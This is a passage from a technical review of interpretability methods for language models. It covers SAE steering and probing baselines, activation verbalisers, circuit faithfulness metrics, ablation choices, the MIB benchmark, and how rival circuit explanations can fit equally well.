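The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's own 500 concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train it on the new tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the old concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier. And by keeping the 50 best pairs, they selected the topics for which the SAE had a good latent. This may explain why labelled data improved steering here but not in AxBench, where the list of concepts was fixed. (They also state that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, whereas Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept.)

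Their result is better evidence about what latents do than about whether to steer with them. Some latents clearly push the model towards the topic that activates them, but it is still difficult to pick which ones to use. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked latents are not always the best for steering, and that adding more latents does not steadily improve steering.

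Prompting therefore remains the baseline to beat. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that it can seem an unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters for studying what a direction represents, but not for simply changing the output. Steering could still be worthwhile where models don't follow prompts, but a paper that claims this should compare the two methods on such cases.

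### Discovering unknown concepts

Another reply is that the negative results are correct but apply only to tasks where the concept is known in advance. In probing and steering, the researcher supplies a concept such as legal language, so a method trained on examples of that concept has an advantage. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to tasks where the goal is to find the concept. For example, an auditor might want to know which unanticipated properties of an application bias a model's decision, but can't label examples of a property they haven't thought of.

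The critics' own work gives this argument some support. Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded without detecting harmful intent. They removed this and similar differences before running the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from faults the SAE had exposed.

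Similarly, a latent for ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect wrong labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the original label for 25% of them. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

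Smith and colleagues then found both faults again with logistic regression. For the punctuation problem, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looked at where its score was highest. SAEs were therefore not necessary, although the researchers already knew what to look for by then. They say it is unclear whether they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, short of reading through the data. The SAE did have one measurable advantage on CoLA, where the single latent agreed with the language models' vote on apparently mislabelled sentences much more often than logistic regression did.

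A discovery claim needs a baseline that doesn't have the benefit of hindsight. One group could search the data with an SAE while others spend the same number of hours on cheap alternatives:

- comparing word frequencies between the two sets of texts;
- grouping similar texts and reading a few from each group;
- asking a language model to list the differences;
- reading the texts on which a linear probe scores highest.

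Someone who doesn't know which method produced which idea would then test them all on new data. Suppose each method yields 40 ideas, and 12 of the SAE's and 15 of the language model's hold up. If nine of the confirmed ideas are the same, the SAE found fewer real patterns but added three that the language model missed. Whether those three justify using the SAE depends on how much they matter and the resources it requires. Researchers could also plant a few known faults in the data and count how many each method misses.

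The argument for discovery is reasonable, and the negative results on known concepts don't refute it. But establishing it requires a comparison with a simpler method, which anecdotes about a useful latent don't provide.

### Putting activations into words

Some newer methods use a language model, the verbaliser, to describe a target model's activations in plain English. The baseline for these methods is a model given only the target's input text. Suppose the input is a sentence about the United States and the verbaliser correctly answers that the currency is the dollar. The verbaliser may have recovered the country's name from the activations and supplied the currency from its own training, in which case the answer doesn't show whether the target encodes the currency.

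*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's prompt without further training, while LIT fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. The baseline was the same language model, given the original text and the question.

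| Average accuracy | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did badly even though it produced one answer per layer and got credit if any was right. The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. This approach matched LIT on most tasks. On currencies, for instance, it scored 0.82 against LIT's 0.79.

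To test whether the answers reflected the target model's knowledge or the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about fictional people that the verbaliser had never seen. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes about a person's name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts between people. Both methods scored zero when the names and attributes were invented.

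Li and colleagues also reversed the situation by teaching the invented facts only to the verbaliser. LIT averaged 0.27 over six attributes, compared with 0.24 when the target had learned the facts too. A faithful verbaliser should have scored lower when the target had not learned them. Li and colleagues argue that it would score zero, which is too strict because each attribute had at most ten possible values and a guess would sometimes be right. A linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so it is also unclear how much information about these people the activations contained.

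In 2026, researchers began designing tests around this problem. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) studied verbalisers that answer free-form questions about activations. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part, whose answer might be found in the activations of the first part but should not be clear from its text. Training on these questions raised the chance-adjusted score on their new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest improvement from any single change. All their changes together raised it to 0.435.

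In one direct comparison, the task was to explain why the model Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last token's activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. With 50, it beat Qwen3-8B itself reading the full text, so setup choices like this can determine which method scores higher. On another task, detecting sycophancy, the oracle's accuracy was 50% because it tended to answer "No" to everything, but its AUROC was 0.83. Anyone comparing methods by accuracy at a fixed threshold would have dismissed the oracle.

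However, the oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on specific tasks consistently failed to beat linear probes. The researchers also concede that in many settings a person could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, used a task that is harder to solve from text alone. The oracle has to name a secret word that the target learned in fine-tuning but never outputs. A text-only baseline is still necessary, because the outputs might contain clues to the word.

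Natural language autoencoders need a different check. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, but the descriptions contain false claims about the input text, at a rate that does not fall as training continues. A description can also allow accurate rebuilding without giving insight into the studied model's computation. The text that model has read determines its activation, so a good paraphrase of the text might be enough to rebuild much of the activation.

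*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) measures how well someone can make predictions from an explanation without seeing the source text. It separately checks whether the source text supports the explanation's claims. A natural baseline for both tests would be a summary by a model that has read the text but not the activations.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

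Every method should have the same labelled examples, including any used to choose a latent. In AxBench, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when labelled examples were used to choose its latent. Researchers should choose settings on one part of the data and report results on another, preferably including examples from a different source, since the gap between SAEs and linear probes on harmful requests was clearest on such examples.

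Equal tuning is harder to verify. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each baseline, which is easy to report. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their method by hand over several rounds, though they sensibly held out one layer and four forums. When a baseline score is copied from an earlier paper, the baseline has not been tuned for the new task. At the least, a paper should state how many settings the researchers tried for each method and which they adjusted after seeing results.

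The baseline should be the strongest simple method that a practitioner would consider. For a latent said to detect legal text, the baselines are a word-count classifier and a linear probe. For steering, the baseline is a well-written prompt, and for a verbaliser, it is a model that reads the text. A claimed circuit should instead be compared with other sets of components.

Cost can change which method is preferable. AxBench's training examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent. Training an SAE may take many hours on an expensive GPU, but someone who downloads a released SAE avoids that cost and can use the SAE for thousands of concepts. Papers should therefore report the cost of building the method and of each new use.

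Finally, a paper should report the uncertainty of the difference between the methods, which separate error bars don't provide. Suppose the legal latent classifies 930 of 1,000 passages correctly and a keyword list classifies 915. If $b$ is the number of passages that only the latent gets right and $c$ the number that only the keyword list gets right, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

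$$\text{SE}=\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

With $b=50$ and $c=35$, the latent leads by 1.5 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of 1.8 points, so the keyword list may be just as good. With $b=20$ and $c=5$, the lead is the same but the margin is only 1.0 points, so the latent is probably better. Each method's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a reader can't distinguish the cases from the accuracies alone.

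Even a precise estimate of the difference between two methods applies only to the dataset used. Bricken and colleagues found an advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, but it may be one of the few where such an advantage exists. Showing that one method is generally better requires testing both on many tasks, and the uncertainty should be estimated from how much the difference varies between tasks.

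## What must a circuit be compared with?

A circuit is a claim about which of the model's own components carry out a task. Researchers compare it with the full model, with what is left of the model when they ablate the circuit, and with other sets of components. They can't use a keyword list as a baseline, as they could for a legal latent that finds contracts, because a keyword list doesn't identify any of the model's components.

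Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out a circuit of 26 heads for this task by hand. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use that information to turn attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

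### A faithfulness score, worked through

A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. For IOI, researchers usually take the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" and average this difference over many prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

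$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, $m(C)$ is the average when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average when everything is ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one, and a score of 1 means it matches the model.

Suppose the average logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3.2 for the circuit and 2 for the empty circuit. Then $f$ is 1.2/2, or 0.6. Wang and colleagues used a simpler formula, dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's, which here gives 80%. Neither formula is wrong, but a reader who sees "80% faithful" needs to know that an empty circuit would score 50% on the same formula.

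An average can also hide large errors. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 2, and the circuit's are 3 and 5, both average 4 and $f$ is exactly 1, although the circuit is off by 3 on each prompt. Averaging the absolute difference between the model and the circuit on each prompt avoids this, but a lower score is then better. $f$ can rise above 1 if the circuit leaves out components that reduce the logit difference.

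### Completeness, minimality and random circuits

The whole model is perfectly faithful to itself, so faithfulness alone is no evidence that a task depends on a few components. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary.

A faithful circuit can be incomplete. If GPT-2 had two mechanisms that could each produce "Mary" and the circuit contained only one, the model would still output "Mary" with the circuit ablated.

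Random circuits of the same size serve as the null control. How researchers sample them matters, because connections picked at random may not form a path from input to output, and a circuit without such a path is easy to outperform.

### Five tests on six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests. They treated a circuit as a set of edges, meaning connections between components. Three of the tests are strict:

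- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts and lower on the other half. They allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: with the circuit ablated, the remaining model's score should no longer vary with the full model's score from prompt to prompt. If it does, the circuit has left out something relevant.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added a random path to the circuit and removed one of its edges, and repeated this at least 1,000 times.

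They applied the tests to two hand-built circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. The hand-built ones come from Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so the true circuit is known. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Durs" as "Dursley" when that name has already appeared. The docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

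| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

(The caption of the original results table gives the ticks the opposite meaning, but the text makes clear that a tick is a pass.)

A circuit passes each strict test when the researchers find no significant departure from the ideal, so a bad circuit could pass if they use too few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so the circuit in the two-prompt example meets the ideal by scoring higher than the model once and lower once.

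The other two tests are more flexible. For sufficiency, the researchers built 100 circuits from random paths between input and output and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of them. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, it has to beat 96 of the 100. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits 90% of the model's size, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits 30% of its size. Beating random circuits of equal size is therefore a low bar for a carefully studied circuit.

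The last test, partial necessity, checks whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model. For IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

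They could also remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The published circuits are far better than random ones, but they leave out relevant components, include irrelevant ones, or both.

### What replaces the ablated activations

All of these results depend on how the researchers did the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what value to replace them with, which tokens to ablate at, whether to destroy information or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. It compares seven well-known papers, no two of which used the same combination.

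The replacement value determines what information the ablation removes.

| Replacement | What it removes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component outputs | Zero is an arbitrary value and may be far from normal activity |
| Random noise added to the input | Much of the information in the affected tokens | The model may behave abnormally |
| Mean over many prompts | Whatever varies between those prompts | The result depends on the prompts |
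| Value from another prompt, the donor | Whatever differs between the two prompts | The donor helps to define the task |

The choice of donor prompt can change which heads count as part of the circuit. If the donor has three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", the circuit has to carry both the names in the original prompt and the fact that one of them is repeated. If the donor only changes the second "John" to "Mary", both prompts contain the same two names. A head that only carries the names then has much the same activation on both prompts, so ablating it has little effect and it seems unimportant.

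Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge, or connection, changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test leaves in place every connection between the heads they kept, including any that don't belong to the proposed circuit, so it can't show whether they identified the right connections. Miller and colleagues conclude that existing faithfulness scores reflect researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

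### A peak at layer 16 and a head with the wrong sign

The same choices also affect which components researchers find. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", for activation patching. They either added strong random noise to the tokens for "The Eiffel Tower" or replaced them with a similar phrase, "The Colosseum". They then restored activations from a run on the clean prompt and measured how far the right answer recovered.

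They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of such prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP blocks peaked clearly near layer 16, a pattern that an earlier study had taken as evidence about where the model recalls facts. There was no clear peak there with replacement. Across several versions of the experiment, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak.

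On IOI, the noise method made one head in the first layer seem to reduce performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda examined the head's attention and found that it largely stopped detecting the repeated name under noise. They think the noise disrupted the head, which would make the apparent harm a method artefact.

The way researchers score the output can also hide components. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run and a harmful head lowers it to 0.1%. The probability falls by less than one percentage point, but the logit difference falls by about 2.3 if the rival answer's probability stays the same. On IOI with replaced names, probability detected one of two heads known to work against the right answer, while the logit difference detected both. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens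 and measuring logit differences.

### One comparison, two winners

The choice of ablation can change which of two IOI circuits appears more faithful. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and one found by Edge Pruning, an automated method that learns which connections to keep.

| Replacement | Wang and colleagues' circuit | Edge Pruning circuit |
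|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 1.486 |
| Donor prompt | 0.644 | 1.002 |

With mean ablation, the hand-made circuit's effect is close to the model's, while the Edge Pruning circuit overshoots by almost half. With donor prompts, the Edge Pruning circuit matches the model almost exactly, and the hand-made one loses more than a third of the effect. A paper that used only one of these ablations could therefore rank either circuit first, depending on which ablation it used.

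The donor comparison favours Edge Pruning in one respect, because the researchers used faithfulness under donor ablation to choose the size of its circuit. This is a good reason to report how a circuit was tuned, but it doesn't make either row wrong.

### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong one of the two names on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. They kept all 884, sampled 10,000 of the rest, and recorded how often each circuit made the same choice as the model. Besides Edge Pruning, they tested two other automated methods, ACDC and EAP-IG. ACDC removes connections when doing so barely changes the output, and EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. The table gives the results with mean ablation.

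| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

When the model gives the wrong name, these circuits mostly give the right one. An overall figure would conceal this, because errors are so rare. Wang and colleagues' circuit makes the same choice as the model on

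$$0.9912\times99.5\%+0.0088\times15.2\%\approx98.8\%$$

of all prompts. A rule that always picks the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1% of them, without explaining anything about the model. The other three circuits also fall short of this rule.

A circuit may agree with fewer of the model's errors than its correct answers because the errors are close calls, which any disturbance would flip. The researchers checked this by pairing each error with a correct answer the model gave by a similar margin. On these pairs, Wang and colleagues' circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. Close calls explained more of the gap on science questions from the ARC dataset. For one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, agreement with correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below its 54.9% agreement with errors.

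Circuits do not always reproduce a model's correct answers more often than its errors. On the docstring task, where the model is wrong on about 35% of prompts, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers under mean ablation. A small gap between the two rates can also be a bad sign. With donor prompts, the published docstring circuit's gap shrank from 41 points to 8, mainly because its agreement with correct answers dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%.

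Whether a circuit should reproduce the model's errors is debatable. Someone who claims only that 26 heads enable GPT-2 to solve IOI can reasonably treat the errors as interference from elsewhere in the network. But someone who wants to use the circuit to diagnose mistakes, or who claims that it explains the model's behaviour on these prompts, needs it to make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for the broader claim.

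### Restoring omitted heads

The researchers then searched for the heads that Wang and colleagues' circuit was missing. From 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position, they selected 63 to add. On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 errors. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of them, up from 14.2% before the additions, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

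Adding heads might have improved the circuit regardless of which heads were chosen. To test this, the researchers built random extensions with a matched structure, which reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. At the median, having more heads could account for about a quarter of the improvement. The researchers also shifted the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, by an amount that made it lose about as many correct answers as the extended circuit. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

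Some of the errors depended on the object in the sentence. For the 137 newly reproduced errors, the researchers replaced what the added heads read at the position of the object (for example, "bone") with what they would have read from "snack". In 107 cases, the circuit switched to the correct name. When the researchers held fixed the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to influence the answer partly through heads already in the published circuit.

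This is good evidence that the original circuit left out something the model uses, and the selected heads did much better than random ones on fresh data. But the extended circuit has more than three times as many head–position pairs as the original, so it is harder to understand. On another set of 5,200 prompts, its agreement with correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 points the researchers had been willing to accept. The case study also covers only one circuit and one task.

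### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

If faithfulness is a good measure, a circuit that better reproduces the model's answers should usually score higher than another of the same size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), by largely the same group, tested this on fourteen tasks. Four have published circuits in trained language models, and the other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small models, each trained to contain a known circuit.

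They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer, always using donor ablation with three donors per prompt. For the greater-than task, they counted any later year as a success. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with higher faithfulness does worse on the second test.

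They first made pairs of circuits without any discovery method, by taking a known or published circuit and replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others, keeping the size constant. Donor ablation misranked 4.4–7.8% of these pairs on the four language-model tasks and 0.7–16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. With zero ablation, the rate on the greater-than task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance.

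An altered circuit could even score higher than the known one. In one InterpBench model, the known circuit gave the model's answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers compared it with 180 altered versions under zero ablation, and the faithfulness scores put 129 of the 180 pairs in the wrong order. In those pairs, the circuit with the higher score matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

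They also ran four automated discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method produced. The table gives results for the four language-model tasks. The loss is the average difference in answer agreement among misranked pairs, in percentage points.

| Discovery method | Misranked, donor | Loss, donor | Misranked, zero | Loss, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
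| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs that the circuit's own components receive, and a circuit may score well because it tolerates those changes. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. At least one combination corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts for 96 of the pairs, and for 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and measure how often it reverses them.

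The results with donor ablation are less alarming than the headline rates make them look. On most of the language-model tasks, 100 prompts with three donors give 300 answers, so a loss of one point is three answers, and another 100 prompts might reverse the ranking. In the experiment with altered circuits, donor ablation misranked only 81 of 2,399 comparisons with a known or published circuit, and the loss was always under five points. Larger losses occurred between two altered circuits, in 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs on the language-model tasks.

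The second test also uses ablation. The researchers defined the better circuit by its answers under donor ablation, so the high rates for zero ablation partly measure disagreement between two kinds of ablation. These rates are strong evidence against using zero ablation to select circuits, but weaker evidence that faithfulness fails in general. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

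### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark standardises

Many of these disputes arise because each paper sets up its own test. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, standardizes most of the test. It has four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and ARC), a fixed set of models, and a donor prompt for every example. Researchers find circuits on public data and submit them for scoring on a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data. There are two public leaderboards, one for circuits and one for methods that locate a single variable, such as the carried digit in a sum.

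For circuits, MIB scores the discovery method and not an individual circuit. A researcher submits circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A circuit scores higher on CPR, which is better, when it includes the components that help with the task. CMD measures how far the circuit is from matching the model, so a circuit needs the components that hurt the model's performance as well to reach the best score of zero. Mueller and colleagues separated the two metrics because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both.

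Random circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.04 or less on seven of the eleven combinations of task and model. Comparison with random circuits also helps to spot failures. On IOI in Llama 3.1 8B, information flow routes, a method that finds circuits without ablation, scored 0.84, which is worse than the 0.74 for random circuits.

But large circuits dominate the CMD, because the interval from 50% to 100% of the edges makes up half of the area. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at up to 5% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 10% onwards. Its CMD would be about 0.07, which looks excellent, but the method would be useless to someone who wants a circuit small enough to study. Circuits that recovered nothing until they contained the whole model would score about 0.75, so random circuits set a very low standard on this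 metric. Readers should look at the faithfulness at each size as well as the total.

A leaderboard can show that one method beats another on the same prompts with the same ablation, and the private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the test. But winning doesn't guarantee that a method's circuits contain the mechanism. MIB evaluates circuits with donor ablation, and Mueller and colleagues expected methods that also use donor ablation to do better, which they did. Measuring the effect of every edge directly gave the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2, 0.02. But in a model with a known IOI circuit, the same approach ranked the true edges worse than random scores did (an AUROC of 0.28 against 0.44), though the researchers used fewer examples for this slow method.

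A circuit can also score well while failing to reproduce many of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues found circuits for the harder ARC questions in Gemma 2 2B with a CMD of 0.05. At 1% of the edges, the circuit reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

### The minimum for a circuit claim

A paper that proposes a circuit should report at least the following:

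- the circuit's size, whether the unit is a head or an edge, and how many the model has;
- the prompts, the replacement values, the token positions and the formula for faithfulness, with the raw scores of the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit;
- the scores of random circuits of the same size, with how many there were and how the researchers drew them;
- what happens when the researchers ablate the circuit and keep everything else, and when they remove its parts one at a time;
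- how often the circuit gives the model's answer, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong, with the number of each;
- the main result under a second reasonable ablation, and at several circuit sizes if the discovery method allows it;
- how many circuits the researchers tried, which score they used to choose among them, and whether a rerun finds the same one.

For a small model, most of these comparisons require only more runs on the same prompts. In a large model, removing every edge in turn may take too long. Researchers can then test a random sample of edges and report how many they tested, but they should not call the circuit minimal based on that sample.

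## What should a paper report when several explanations fit equally well?

Two different circuits can both pass all of these tests. The explanation is then non-identifiable, and researchers have to find an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results, or report that they can't tell them apart.

### Two routes to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a very small case. In terms of the legal example, let $X$ be 1 if a passage is a contract and 0 if it isn't. Two components both copy $X$, and the model writes "hereinafter" ($Y=1$) if either of them is active:

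$$A=X,\qquad B=X,\qquad Y=A\ \text{or}\ B$$

Suppose a researcher tests each possible circuit with zero ablation. Testing {A} sets B to zero, so $Y=A=X$, which matches the model's output. The circuit {B} also matches it, and {A, B} leaves the model unchanged, so all three are perfectly faithful. Only the empty circuit fails, because it never outputs "hereinafter".

Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B doesn't change the model, so no rule that treats the two alike can choose between them.

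Intervening on one component at a time does settle the question. The table shows the output under each intervention.

| | No intervention | Set A to 0 | Set A to 1 | Set B to 0 | Set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | X | X | 1 | X | 1 |
| {A} | X | 0 | 1 | X | X |
| {B} | X | X | X | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | X | X | 1 | X | 1 |

Activation patching with a contract as the donor would set A to 1, which makes the model write "hereinafter" in a recipe. The circuit {B} wrongly predicts no change. Only {A, B} matches the model in every column, but the preference for small circuits ruled it out.

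A researcher who has run only the first test should report that either component is enough and that the circuit could be A, B or both. Further interventions can rule out circuits that fit exactly but can't add new ones, so a paper can't make its answer unique by testing less. The example is easy because the two routes are known in advance. In a large network, a second route may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal it is an unsolved problem.

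### 45,543 interpretations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that made no errors. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found an average of 536 valid assignments per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

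They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that might hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they used interchange interventions, which replace the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input, make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps where the outputs agree. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

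Interchange interventions were enough to distinguish the circuits in the two-route example, but not the two algorithms here. A perfect IIA for one hypothesis doesn't rule out its rivals, which might pass the same test.

The totals are large partly because the researchers counted two circuits separately even if they differed by a single connection, and did the same for copies of one algorithm in different neurons. Many of the 45,543 interpretations may therefore differ in ways that few people would care about. The two algorithms with perfect scores are a more serious problem than the totals.

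As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, so models that perform many tasks may have fewer competing explanations.

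Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. But those layers have only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about large models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but argue that anyone who believes this needs to show why.

### Alignment maps that can fit anything

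Language models rarely have a separate neuron for a variable such as the order of two names. Researchers therefore transform the activation with an alignment map, replace part of the result with the corresponding part from another input, and transform it back. They usually restrict the map to rotations and similar linear operations, which assumes that the model stores each variable along a few directions. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not require that restriction.

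Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, the test can't fail. If a network solves a task, some map aligns it perfectly with any algorithm for that task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- every input produces a different activation at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
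- the network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why a powerful map passes so easily. Each input has its own activation, so the map can identify the input from its activation. A swap then creates a combination of values that may not match any ordinary input, and the map can turn that combination into any activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map is a lookup table of correct answers that the network only has to output.

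The researchers then trained such maps, using neural networks that can run in reverse. For the IOI task, their algorithm's single variable recorded the order of the names. The map reached near-perfect IIA on Pythia models with random weights at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest of these models began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint. A linear map came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and its scores roughly followed the model's progress.

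The choice of map also changed where a variable seemed to be. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, the result of each comparison was much harder to find with linear maps in the third layer than in earlier ones. With the non-linear map, there was no such difference between layers.

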